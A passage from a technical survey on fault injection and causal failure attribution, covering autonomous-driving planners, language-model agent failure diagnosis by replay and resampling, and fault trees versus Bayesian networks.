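relevance = max(change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s, average shift in planned path / 1.5 m)

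An object is relevant if its score exceeds 1. The researchers set these thresholds by reordering the list of objects, which should make no difference. In 1% of cases, reordering alone changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres a second, which is itself a weakness of the network.

They combined the attention weights in three ways. The table shows results for the sum over all layers of the network. Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention identified, and precision is the share of identified objects that were relevant. Each column uses the cut-off that gave the best overall result for that measure, so no single setting achieves both:

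| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes each way | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes each way | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention tended to be highest for the vehicle directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest this is because PlanT was trained to imitate a program that sets its speed by the vehicle in front. This focus works on a simple road but not at junctions. In one scene, attention was highest for a vehicle leaving the junction ahead, and the method missed another crossing the car's path.

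The researchers' definition of relevance may partly explain the low precision. If two stopped vehicles are close together in a queue, removing either one may leave the planned speed almost unchanged, because the car still has to stop for the other. Both would then count as irrelevant, and attention would lose precision for identifying either. Removing pairs of objects would reveal such cases. An object that changes the planned speed by 1.9 metres a second also counts as irrelevant, although a change of that size could matter where space is tight.

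These problems do not explain why attention missed about half of the relevant objects when there were two. Removing objects and comparing the plans is therefore a better way for testers to choose which object to delete or shift in a fault injection campaign than relying on attention. For a planner like PlanT, this takes one extra run of the network per object, without simulating the rest of the drive. It measures only the effect on the plan at that moment, so testers still need a full simulation to find out whether the changed plan leads to a crash.

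## Can the same be done for agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model works through a task in steps. At each step, the model reads a record of the task so far and writes an output, which usually includes a tool call, such as a database search or an instruction to send an email. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result, called the observation, to the record. In a multi-agent system, several models with different roles take turns.

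Suppose an agent handles compensation claims for an online shop. A fault can be a wrong tool result, such as a search that returns last year's refund policy, or a bad plan, such as paying first and checking the order later. Or the model may state that a parcel arrived on time when the delivery record shows otherwise. The false statement then stays in the record as an error, and every later step reads it. The failure is the wrong refund at the end. (Papers on agents use these words more loosely and usually call the wrong step itself an error.)

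Tool faults are the easiest to inject. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and changes the tools' responses. The program can inject twelve types of fault in three families: tool execution, data quality and security. Across five agent set-ups, the average pass rate was about 90% for tool execution and security faults, but slightly under half for data quality faults. Data quality faults are probably harder to handle because wrong data in the usual format looks normal, whereas an agent can react to an error message.

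*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also covers faults between agents, such as a request sent to the wrong agent. Its 275 runs include fault-free runs on the same inputs, much like the paired runs in driving simulators. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

*Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied false statements that an agent carries forward. The agent answered 346 questions about proteins and got 141 wrong. Other programs checked its claims against the literature, replaced false ones with corrections, kept the earlier context unchanged and reran the steps that followed. This repaired 65 of the 141 failures (46%). The rate was 49% when the agent had found the right evidence but failed to connect it to the answer, and 36% when it had relied on a false fact.

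Some of these repairs may be due to luck, because the method keeps trying edits until a rerun gives the right answer or the attempts run out.

### Labelling the decisive step

IRCA finds faulty driving modules by inserting correct outputs from a simulator. A simulator can't supply the one correct output for a language model, because many different sentences or tool calls could be acceptable. Developers therefore often ask another language model, called a judge, to read the record and name the step at fault.

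*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for testing such judges. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction is enough to turn the failure into a success:

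t* = the smallest t for which Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1

Here τ is the failed run and a′ a corrected action. R replaces step t with a′ and reruns everything after it, and Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, turned this definition into a procedure for labelling runs automatically. (Guibin Zhang led this team, and Shaokun Zhang led the Who&When team.)

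For a failed run, AgenTracer gives a language model the record, any error messages and the correct solution. The model proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system runs on from there. If the run still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on until a correction succeeds, and AgenTracer labels that step. For a successful run, it corrupts randomly chosen steps one at a time, reruns the system after each, and labels the first corrupted step that leads to a failure. This produced over 2,000 labelled runs covering coding, mathematics and general tasks.

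Chance can distort both kinds of label, because the published algorithm reruns each change only once. Suppose the real mistake is at step 10, and a rerun with a useless correction succeeds 10% of the time. AgenTracer tries the nine earlier steps first, and the chance that at least one of those reruns succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. A rerun with a harmless corruption may also fail because the agent is unreliable.

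The team then used the labelled runs to train AgenTracer-8B, a small judge. The table shows how often it and some larger models of 2025 named the right step on Who&When without seeing the correct answer to the task:

| Judge | Hand-crafted systems | Automatically generated systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.9% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 20.7% | 37.3% |

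The small judge did far better than two of the large models, but not clearly better than Claude Sonnet 4. The percentages for hand-crafted systems imply 58 test runs, so the judge's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 on those systems is a single run.

### Replaying a successful beginning

*Who&When Pro*, by Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks and covers text, images and video. To create each one, the program replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects an error at one step and lets the agent continue. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a judge on this data, describes 18 types of error and reports that the benchmark keeps a run only if the injection turned success into failure.

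The steps before the injected error are copied exactly from the successful run. Liu and colleagues argue that AgenTracer can't guarantee this match because it regenerates the whole run. But even with an exact copy, chance can affect what happens after the injection. If the agent would have failed 20% of the time from that point even without the error, about one in five harmless injections would pass the filter.

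An injection can also leave traces that reveal which step was faulty. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines the part of the benchmark in which an agent called ALFAgent plays text-based household games. The injected runs contain no written reasoning after the faulty step, so a method that picks the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time without understanding the task.

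Judges trained on these labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points. When the researchers added task-related reasoning after the faulty step, the trained judges lost up to 99 points, while untrained ones lost at most nine. The trained judges had learned to locate the fault by where the reasoning stops. Natural failures have no such marker, so high accuracy on injected errors may not carry over to them.

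### How well do current models name the faulty step?

A more general problem is that a rule based on position alone can often find the labelled step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, therefore report a judge's score as its gain over such a rule. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined, but close to chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step.

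Newer models also disagree with each other. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares judges on 47 failed runs and ten successful ones included as decoys. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3, the most similar pair, marked the same step in only 21 of the 57 runs. The three main judges from different model families all agreed in three runs.

The GPT-6 judges almost always reported a mistake in a failed run, but they also reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. GPT-5.5 and o3 reported no mistake in about a quarter of the failures. Two human annotators rarely flagged the decoys, but they chose the same answer in only 15 of 30 failed runs. An accuracy figure means little when people disagree this often about the correct label, so several researchers now test a diagnosis by rerunning the agent.

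### Causal Agent Replay: making one choice again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent's run as a structural causal model. At step k, the agent's state sₖ contains its instructions, its list of tools and the record so far. The language model draws an action aₖ from the probability distribution π(· | sₖ), which Shah calls the policy. The tool returns an observation oₖ, and a scoring function rates the whole run between 0 and 1.

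The software offers five interventions on a step. It can:

- draw the action again from the same policy
- force a particular action
- replace the observation
- edit the record
- switch to a different model from that step onwards

Replacing the observation amounts to injecting a tool fault. To find a cause, Shah relies on resampling, which means drawing the action again. The software keeps all earlier steps unchanged, resamples step k and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times and measures how far the share of bad outcomes falls.

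In an invented example, an agent sends a customer too large a refund. It reads an outdated policy in step 1, pays without checking the amount in step 2, and writes a confirmation in step 3. The wrong refund goes out only if the agent makes both mistakes, in steps 1 and 2. Each time the agent repeats one of these steps, it has a 30% chance of making that step's mistake, whether or not it makes the other one.

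| Step resampled | Recorded steps kept | Chance of a wrong refund | Reduction from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 91 points |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 70 points |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 100% | 0 points |

Resampling step 1 has the largest effect, but only because it also gives the agent a new chance at step 2, so even a harmless first step would show an effect. Shah therefore calls the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero the "point of commitment". Here that is step 2, the last point at which a new choice could still make the run succeed.

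Which step the rule selects depends partly on the number of reruns. If resampling step 3 saved 5% of runs, 20 reruns would probably show one success or none, and the rule would still select step 2. With several hundred reruns, it would select step 3.

### Sharing the blame between steps

Shah's second method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Naming only step 2 would leave out step 1's contribution, and adding the effects, 91 and 70 points, would give 161 points, more than the whole risk.

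The software holds some set of steps at their recorded actions, resamples the others and measures the chance of a bad outcome:

| Steps held at their recorded actions | Chance of a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 1 only | 30% |
| 2 only | 30% |
| 1 and 2 | 100% |

It then adds the steps to the held set one at a time, in every possible order. Step 1 comes before step 2 in half of the orders and raises the chance from 9% to 30%, or 21 points. In the other half it comes after step 2 and raises the chance from 30% to 100%, or 70 points. Its Shapley value is the average:

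½ × (0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455

Step 2 gets the same value by symmetry, and step 3 gets zero. The values add up to 0.91, which is the bad outcome that occurred, counted as 1, minus the 9% risk with no steps held. Shah tested the software on a synthetic model with this structure, and it estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about zero for the three steps.

Now suppose that either mistake would have been enough, as with the missed van and the broken brakes. With step 1 held, resampling step 2 changes nothing, so the point-of-commitment rule identifies only step 1. The chance of a wrong refund is 51% with no steps held and 100% once either mistake is held, so the Shapley values are 0.245 each. They show that both mistakes matter, but a developer cannot tell from them alone whether both mistakes were needed or either was enough.

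A real agent is harder to handle than the example. The software may have to hold a payment for one order fixed while the agent looks up a different order, and the resulting run would make no sense. The number of reruns also grows quickly. For a run of 66 steps, adding the steps one at a time in a single sequence, with ten reruns per set, takes about 660 reruns.

Resampling also fails on mistakes that an agent makes every time. If the agent always reads the outdated policy and skips the check, every rerun ends in the wrong refund and no step shows any effect. The developer must then change a step directly, for example by forcing the agent to open the current policy. So far, Shah has checked the two methods only on two small synthetic models, not on real agent failures with a known cause.

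### Why reruns differ from the original

Causal Agent Replay tests a new choice in the same state where the agent made the original one, so the software has to rebuild that state. Shah mentions that the outputs of hosted language models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The order in which a server adds numbers can change with the other requests it is handling, which can affect the output. Recording each model output avoids this problem for the steps before the intervention, but the steps after it must be rerun repeatedly.

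Tools add their own randomness. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replay reconstructed 70 of 94 runs, and the other 24 had printed values that change on every run. A web page may also have changed since the original run, and a sent email can't be undone. Shah's demonstrations therefore use mock tools and leave out real ones with side effects.

Even a saved copy of the environment may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each one with fixed actions and no language model. Continuations from restored copies of the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original continuation in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20%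 of the time.

The copies had started the random number sequence from the beginning, while the original run was already partway through it. Saving the position in the sequence removed every difference. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps such as email and music, without calling a language model. They counted a replay as faithful if its printed output, database changes and test results matched the original. With the documented settings, 42 replays were faithful. When they also reset the random seed before every interaction, 68 replays were faithful.

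Most of the rejected runs differed from the original in harmless ways. In 25 of the 29, the first mismatch was in text about when a login token, a temporary pass that proves the agent is logged in, would expire. At least 24 of these 25 reached the same database state and test result as the original. In the other four rejected runs, the output and test result matched the original but the database did not.

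Passing all three checks was not always enough either. In one run, the agent logged in 20 times. Two replays of that run passed the checks, but one produced the same token for every login and the other produced 20 different tokens. The researchers then had the program log out with the latest token and add an item to a playlist with the first token. Adding the item failed in the first replay, because logging out had cancelled the shared token, and worked in the second. A developer who tested a correction at that point could get opposite results depending on which replay they used.

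### ReplayRCA: comparing a correction with a placebo

Canale and Soulis avoid much of this difficulty by building a simulated back office for an online shop in which every tool is deterministic. In their benchmark, ReplayRCA, a judge receives the record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the state before that step and checks that every earlier observation is identical. It then executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue from there five times.

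It also continues five times after repeating the agent's original action at the same step. This placebo shows how often the agent would have recovered anyway:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The placebo matters because agents often recover when they get another try. When the software picked steps at random and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A method that counted every success as a repair would have credited these to the diagnosis, even though the action had not changed.

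One failure shows how much the exact correction matters. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its 44-step run failed because of a missing or incomplete email. The 13 judges proposed four kinds of correction:

| Correction | Judges | Successes after correction | Successes after placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up one of the orders | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
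| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last correction made the result worse. Five continuations are too few to judge a single case, since even three successes against none could easily be chance (an exact test gives a p-value of 0.17). The averages over all 62 failures are more reliable.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at 51 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. GPT-6 Astra reached 43 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 36, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. So current models can often find a useful correction, but the experiment doesn't show which model is best at it.

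The results also show why agreement with a label is a poor substitute for measuring causal repair. If Canale and Soulis had scored each judge by how often it chose the step most other judges chose, GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of eighth. Choosing the last step is a shortcut that works on labelled benchmarks, but when they forced another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to correct that step, its causal repair fell from 45 to 28 points.

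All 62 failures came from small models in one simulated environment, and 41 came from a single model. The researchers also selected failures that the agent rarely escaped when restarted from its first irreversible action, so the test includes few occasional mistakes, the kind that resampling can detect.

### Should every diagnosis require a rerun?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history should have to test the claim. The tester restores the state partway through the run, changes only the suspected part of the history and lets the same agent continue. The change could repair an error, insert one, replace the text with harmless text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. They would also accept an estimate made without a rerun, if the method had proved accurate on cases that were rerun.

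They also ask for a "replay certificate", a measurement of how closely restored runs match the original when nothing is changed. Some claims require an exact match. Others require only that outcomes occur equally often in the original and restored runs, which takes repeated runs to check. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay and Who&When Pro.

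Judges disagree and can succeed by using shortcuts, so there is good reason to require a rerun. The case for the certificate is less complete. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiment, the final score was the same in every condition, even when the restored runs differed from the original along the way. Nobody has yet measured how often an imperfect replay leads a developer to blame the wrong step.

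Editing the history can also make it contradict the database. If the agent has already paid the wrong refund, correcting only the history leaves the payment in the database. The rerun then measures only the effect of what the agent reads. Measuring the full effect of the mistake requires changing the database too, or restarting from before the payment.

### The earliest error and the step that fixes the run

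Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step could repair the run. AgenTracer would label step 5, the earliest step whose correction works. Causal Agent Replay would name step 40 if the agent sometimes checked the policy when it reached that step again. ReplayRCA gives credit for either step.

The two steps are the same when no later step can make up for the first mistake. In an example from the AgenTracer paper, an agent had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula, but at step 2 it retrieved a file with the wrong date. A small judge model wrongly identified step 6, where the code failed, as the error, but fixing the code would still have left the agent analyzing the wrong file.

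The earliest step whose replacement can fix a run may come before the first mistake. If step 3 is a reasonable search, replacing it with a command to open the policy may still prevent the omission at step 5. AgenTracer would then label a correct step as the decisive error. Its instruction to correct only the local error reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

If an agent makes two independent mistakes, such as giving one customer a wrong refund and failing to email another, correcting only one may still leave the run a failure. Such a run has an earliest error, but no single step whose correction would fix the run. AgenTracer's procedure would leave it without a label, so its training data contain few such failures. In ReplayRCA, five of the 62 failures persisted after every judge's correction, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several mistakes.

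A developer who wants to stop the agent from skipping the policy needs to know about step 5, but an operator who only wants to fix the current run may prefer to restart at step 40, which keeps the 39 steps already finished.

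## How do these methods relate to fault trees?

Engineers draw a fault tree before a failure happens, while an investigator uses similar logic afterwards to work out what caused a particular crash. The two approaches combine well when the basic events are broken parts, but less well when they are mistakes by a trained network.

### A tree for a missed pedestrian

Suppose the failure is "the car does not brake for a pedestrian". This happens if the brakes fail, or if the camera and the lidar both miss the pedestrian:

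not detected = camera misses AND lidar misses
no braking = brakes fail OR not detected

"No braking" is the top event, and the brake failure and the two misses are the basic events. Let b, c and l equal 1 if the brakes fail, the camera misses and the lidar misses, and 0 otherwise. Substituting the first line into the second gives the tree's structure function, in which ∨ means OR and ∧ means AND:

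Φ(b, c, l) = b ∨ (c ∧ l)

A cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. This tree has five, but three of them contain an event that isn't needed, such as the camera's miss in {brakes, camera}. That leaves two minimal cut sets, {brakes} and {camera, lidar}. Engineers look first for minimal cut sets with only one event, because the part that fails in that event has no backup.

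The tree also gives the probability that the car fails to brake. If the camera misses 2% of pedestrians, the lidar misses 1%, and their misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.02% of pedestrians. Adding brake failures, which occur in one encounter in 100,000, brings the total to about 0.021% of encounters, or one in 4,800.

### From gates to equations

A fault tree is easy to convert into a causal model. *Extending Causal Models from Machines into Humans*, a 2019 paper, pointed out that the logic of the gates matches the equations of a causal model with true-or-false variables. Caltais and colleagues later gave the full translation. Every event in the tree becomes a variable, and every gate becomes the equation for its output. Each basic event also gets a background variable that determines whether it occurs, so one setting of these background variables describes one possible accident.

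An investigator can now intervene on any event, including intermediate ones. For example, setting "not detected" to false represents a car that somehow detects the pedestrian even though both sensors missed them.

Standard fault trees contain no NOT gates, so an additional fault can never prevent the top event. Caltais and colleagues use this property to determine which events count as causes under each of Halpern and Pearl's three definitions. The definitions differ in what the investigator may do to other events while undoing a suspected cause. Under the modified definition, the investigator may only hold them at their actual values. The original and updated definitions also allow other values, but the updated one requires the failure to persist when the suspected cause is present and only some of the changes are made.

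For the pedestrian tree, the results are as follows:

| Events that occurred | Minimal cut sets that occurred | Causes, original and updated | Causes, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | {brakes} | Brakes | Brakes |
| Camera, lidar | {camera, lidar} | Camera; lidar | Camera; lidar |
| Brakes, camera | {brakes} | Brakes | Brakes |
| All three | {brakes}, {camera, lidar} | Brakes; camera; lidar | Brakes with camera; brakes with lidar |

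If all the events in a minimal cut set occurred, each one is a cause by itself under the original and updated definitions. If each event in the tree feeds only one gate, no other basic event is a cause.

The modified definition differs when more than one minimal cut set has occurred. Its causes are the smallest sets of events whose repair would have prevented the failure, whereas a minimal cut set contains faults that are sufficient to produce it. Each cause must therefore include at least one event from every minimal cut set that occurred. If all three events occur, repairing only the two sensors would not prevent the failure, because the brakes are broken too. Caltais and colleagues analyze a tree of the same shape and name the equivalent of the camera and lidar as a joint cause, which contradicts their own theorem.

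Caltais and colleagues also propose a way to recognise a minimal cut set from its causes. They conclude that a set of events that brings about the failure is minimal if every cause under the modified definition is a single event. The third row of the table is a counterexample, because the brakes are the only basic cause but the camera's miss is superfluous. The test works if it instead requires every event in the set to be a cause by itself.

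### Two trees with the same logic

Another engineer might organise the pedestrian tree by sensor:

camera route fails = brakes fail OR camera misses
lidar route fails = brakes fail OR lidar misses
no braking = camera route fails AND lidar route fails

This tree has the same minimal cut sets and gives the same result for every combination of events, so fault tree analysis treats the two as equivalent. Suppose the brakes fail and the camera misses the pedestrian, but the lidar detects them. Under the original definition, the camera's miss is a cause in the second tree but not in the first.

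The second tree has a separate event for the lidar route, which failed because of the brakes. The original definition lets the investigator suppose that the brakes worked and the lidar route failed anyway. Then the car brakes only if the camera detects the pedestrian. The updated definition rules out this argument, because if the investigator supposes only that the brakes worked, the lidar route works too and the car stops.

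The updated definition can still give different results for other pairs of equivalent trees, and it can classify an event as a cause when that event belongs to no minimal cut set. For basic events, the modified definition depends only on the structure function, so redrawing the tree cannot change the result. This makes it the safest of the three if a camera supplier's share of the blame depends on the result.

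Caltais and colleagues regard this sensitivity to how the tree is drawn as useful. An intermediate event is a real event that could also happen for a reason the engineers left out. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the fusion module in the driving software Apollo discarded pedestrians the camera network had detected. "Not detected" can therefore occur even when a sensor has worked, so the tree needs another basic event for the fusion module discarding a detection.

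### How much computation this takes

For a given tree and accident, checking whether an event is a cause is NP-complete under the original and updated definitions, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Under the modified definition, the check is fast. A program repairs the suspected events and recalculates the tree, then undoes the repairs one at a time to check that each was needed.

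The worst case for the original definition is probably rare. It occurs when an AND gate and an OR gate on the same path share an input, and Caltais and colleagues found such paths in only 10 of 54 real fault trees. Their algorithm is fast when there are few such paths. They have no comparably efficient algorithm for the updated definition.

Finding every cause under the modified definition takes longer than checking one, but existing fault tree software can do it. The engineer removes the events that did not occur, swaps the AND and OR gates and asks for the minimal cut sets of the result. When all three events in the pedestrian tree have occurred, the swapped tree is

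brakes AND (camera OR lidar)

and its minimal cut sets are {brakes, camera} and {brakes, lidar}, the two causes in the table.

### When both sensors miss the same pedestrian

The probability of 0.02% for a double miss assumes that the camera's misses tell us nothing about the lidar's. This is often reasonable for two electronic parts that wear out separately. But trained detectors tend to have trouble with the same scenes, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. Suppose that a tenth of scenes are hard in this way, with the overall miss rates unchanged:

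| | Hard scenes (10%) | Other scenes (90%) | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 15% | 0.56% | 2% |
| Lidar misses | 8% | 0.22% | 1% |
| Both miss | 1.2% | 0.0012% | 0.12% |

Nearly all the double misses occur in the hard scenes:

0.10 × 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.0056 × 0.0022 ≈ 0.0012

The car now misses one pedestrian in about 830 instead of one in 5,000. The minimal cut sets are still correct, but multiplying the two probabilities gives a result six times too low.

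As with dropouts in the rainy fleet, logs and random injections give different results here. In ordinary driving, the lidar misses about 6% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, but it misses only 1% when a tester blinds the camera in randomly chosen encounters.

Engineers can correct the total by adding a basic event, "both sensors miss for a shared reason", with a probability of 0.1%. This also shows that the two sensors are not fully redundant, because the new event is a minimal cut set by itself. But engineers have to measure the 0.1%, and the event does not show which misses to reduce. Halving the camera's misses in hard scenes would nearly halve the double misses, while halving them in all the other scenes would reduce the double misses by less than 0.5%.

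A fault tree's yes-or-no events also suit learned components less well than mechanical ones. A brake valve is either stuck or not, but a detector's chance of missing a pedestrian varies with distance, light and clothing, and changes when developers retrain the network. A tree without NOT gates also cannot represent one error cancelling another, as when both sensors miss a pedestrian but the car brakes anyway because the lidar reports a phantom object in the same place.

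### Turning the tree into a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can include the hard scenes directly. Each event in the tree becomes a variable with a table of probabilities. A basic event's table holds its failure rate, and a gate's table holds only zeros and ones. The engineer then adds a variable for the scene, with arrows to the camera and the lidar, and replaces each sensor's single miss rate with one for hard scenes and one for the rest. The network gives the 0.12% without a special event for shared misses. DriveFI also uses a Bayesian network, but its variables are quantities such as speed and throttle instead of failures.

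*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network for a perception system with two sensors. The first sensor has trouble with small or hidden objects, and the second with heavy traffic and distant objects. These four conditions are independent in the fault tree, but in the network, heavy traffic and small objects make it more likely that the object is hidden. The network's gates are also slightly imperfect, so the system still detects 5% of the objects that both sensors miss.

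The two models differed most in their predictions about removing a condition. The fault tree predicted that the system would never miss an object without heavy traffic, because heavy traffic is the only cause of failure the tree includes for the second sensor. The network predicted that misses would fall by a factor of 3.6. The network's prediction is more believable for a learned detector, since no list of conditions will cover every case in which it misses something.

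The network also distinguishes observing a condition from intervening to change it. The overall miss rate was 2.49 times the rate in scenes where nothing hid the object, but preventing objects from being hidden would reduce misses only by a factor of 1.97. The figures differ because unhidden objects also tend to be larger and in lighter traffic, and preventing the obstruction would not change object size or traffic. In a fault tree with independent basic events, the two figures are always equal, so engineers who are used to trees may not think to check whether they differ.

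In a smaller example, a camera misses 5.5% of objects overall. An image filter that pushes scenes towards high brightness raises the miss rate to 5.66%, even though the camera misses only 4.8% of objects in bright scenes. This is because bright scenes are mostly sunny, and in any given weather the camera misses more objects at high brightness than at medium brightness. A filter that pushes scenes towards medium brightness lowers the miss rate to 5.39%.

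All these numbers are invented, and the two-sensor example is a weak argument against assuming independence. The published tables imply that the sensors miss together only about 6% more often than if they were independent, because traffic has little effect on the first sensor. Whether a real car is closer to this 6% or to the sixfold difference in the pedestrian example has to be measured. In 10,000 encounters with known pedestrians, we would expect two double misses if the sensors were independent and 12 under the hard-scene model, so a test of that size would usually show which assumption is closer to the real car.

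Gansch and colleagues also look for the network's equivalent of minimal cut sets by setting two conditions at once. Heavy traffic with a mostly hidden object multiplied the miss rate by 32, compared with scenes that had neither. They explain that pairs affecting both sensors matter most, while pairs affecting only one rank low. But heavy traffic with a distant object ranks third, multiplying the miss rate by 23, although both conditions act mainly on the second sensor. If one sensor misses 20 times as often, double misses become about 20 times as common, even if the other sensor is no worse. Unlike minimal cut sets, a ranking of risky pairs therefore does not identify which combinations are sufficient for a failure.

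The main drawback of a network is the number of probabilities it needs. A variable with n yes-or-no causes needs a table of 2ⁿ rows, so ten causes require 1,024. Even the small network here needs 42 probabilities, 18 of them to describe how often something hides the object. Gansch and colleagues recommend that experts draw the graph and that the probabilities come from data, because experts' probability estimates are prone to bias. But some rows describe rare combinations of causes, for which there may be almost no data. Continuous variables such as distance need even more data and computation, so engineers usually divide them into a few categories.

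### Building a tree from injection results

Testers can also use injections to find or check a tree. If adding a fault can never prevent the failure, four injections are enough to check all eight fault combinations in the pedestrian tree. For the tree to be correct, the car must fail to brake when the tester disables only the brakes or blinds both sensors. It must brake when the tester blinds only the camera or only the lidar. The outcomes of the other four combinations follow from these results.

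The number of injections grows quickly with the number of faults. With 20 possible faults there are 1,350 sets of up to three, and testing them all at nine minutes a run would take more than eight days per scenario. Testers can skip any set that contains a known minimal cut set. They also need to find out separately how often each fault occurs, because injection shows only the fault's effects.

Learned components make the results harder to interpret. If a tester blinds the camera in 1,000 randomly chosen encounters, the lidar will miss the pedestrian in about ten of them with no fault injected into it, and the car will not brake. A program that builds a tree from these results might wrongly list the camera alone as a minimal cut set, or wrongly treat the ten failures as noise. If the tester also records what the lidar reported, the program can detect that the lidar missed the pedestrian in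 all ten, and correctly list the camera and lidar together.

Caltais and colleagues mention earlier work that uses an adapted definition of actual cause to generate fault trees from recorded runs that violated a requirement. Such a tree summarises the recorded failures, so it will omit any combination of events that never occurred in them.

### CSnake: joining single injections into a chain

Some failures need several conditions that no single test provides. Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *CSnake*, look for one kind, the self-sustaining cascade, in distributed software, which runs on many computers at once. In these cascades, a fault spreads through the system until it causes itself again, as happened in an Amazon outage in July 2024. The software moved too much data to a few servers, whose status reports grew so large that they arrived late. The management software then treated those servers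 as failed and moved their data to others, which developed the same problem.

CSnake injects one fault at a time into developers' existing tests and runs each test with and without it. It treats any other fault that appears only in the run with the injection as an effect of the injected fault. (Qian and colleagues use "fault" and "error" interchangeably.) If fault A causes B in one test and B causes A in another, CSnake joins the two results into a loop.

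The method found such a loop in HBase, an open-source database, by combining three tests:

1. In a test that creates many tables, a delay in assigning data to servers caused some assignments to fail with an exception.
2. In a test with only three servers, that exception made the load balancer report that it had too few servers to work with.
3. In a longer test, forcing the load balancer to report this made the software repeat the assignments, which adds to the delay in step 1.

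No existing test met all the conditions for the whole loop. Across five systems, CSnake found 15 new bugs of this kind. Developers have confirmed five and fixed two. Injecting a single fault and waiting for it to cause the same fault again would have missed 11 of the 15.

Joining results from different tests is risky, because A may cause B only under conditions in which B cannot cause C. CSnake therefore checks that the program reached B in a similar way in both tests, by comparing the most recent function calls and the outcomes of nearby if-statements. Qian and colleagues saw no loops that combined contradictory conditions, but CSnake raised many false alarms for other reasons. Of the 121 groups of similar loops it reported, 17 were real bugs, including two duplicates. When the search allowed only one delay per loop, 16 of 54 groups were real bugs. Many false alarms were ordinary competition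 for resources, such as heavy reading slowing down writing, which the developers already accept.

None of the tested systems had learned components, and the compatibility check would be hard to apply to systems that have them. A neural network usually performs the same sequence of operations whatever is in the image, so testers could not tell from its function calls and if-statements whether two tests led to a missed pedestrian for the same reason. They would have to compare the scenes instead.

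A standard fault tree could not represent the HBase loop either, because by definition no event in the tree can be one of its own causes. Engineers could unroll the loop into "first delay", "second delay" and so on, but they would have to decide where to stop.

### Why engineers keep using trees

The strongest reason to keep fault trees is that people can check them. A brake engineer who has never studied probability can look at one gate and tell whether an event is missing. It is much harder to notice that one of 42 probabilities should be 4% instead of 0.4%. Fault trees are also familiar in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, where an outside reviewer has to understand and accept the analysis.

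Causal models can supplement fault trees without replacing them. *Causality and Functional Safety* examines how the two relate and extends Hybrid Causal Logic, a method that combines fault trees with Bayesian networks. In *Towards Causal Model-Based Engineering in Automotive System Safety* (2022), Maier, Grabinger and colleagues propose building a causal model of a car's operating conditions, partly from existing fault trees, and using it to find rare, dangerous scenarios to test. Maier and Mottok have also developed BayesianSafety, a tool that combines environmental influences, machine learning and causal reasoning. But according to *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022), Maier and colleagues' ideas for using causal models in car safety are abstract sketches.

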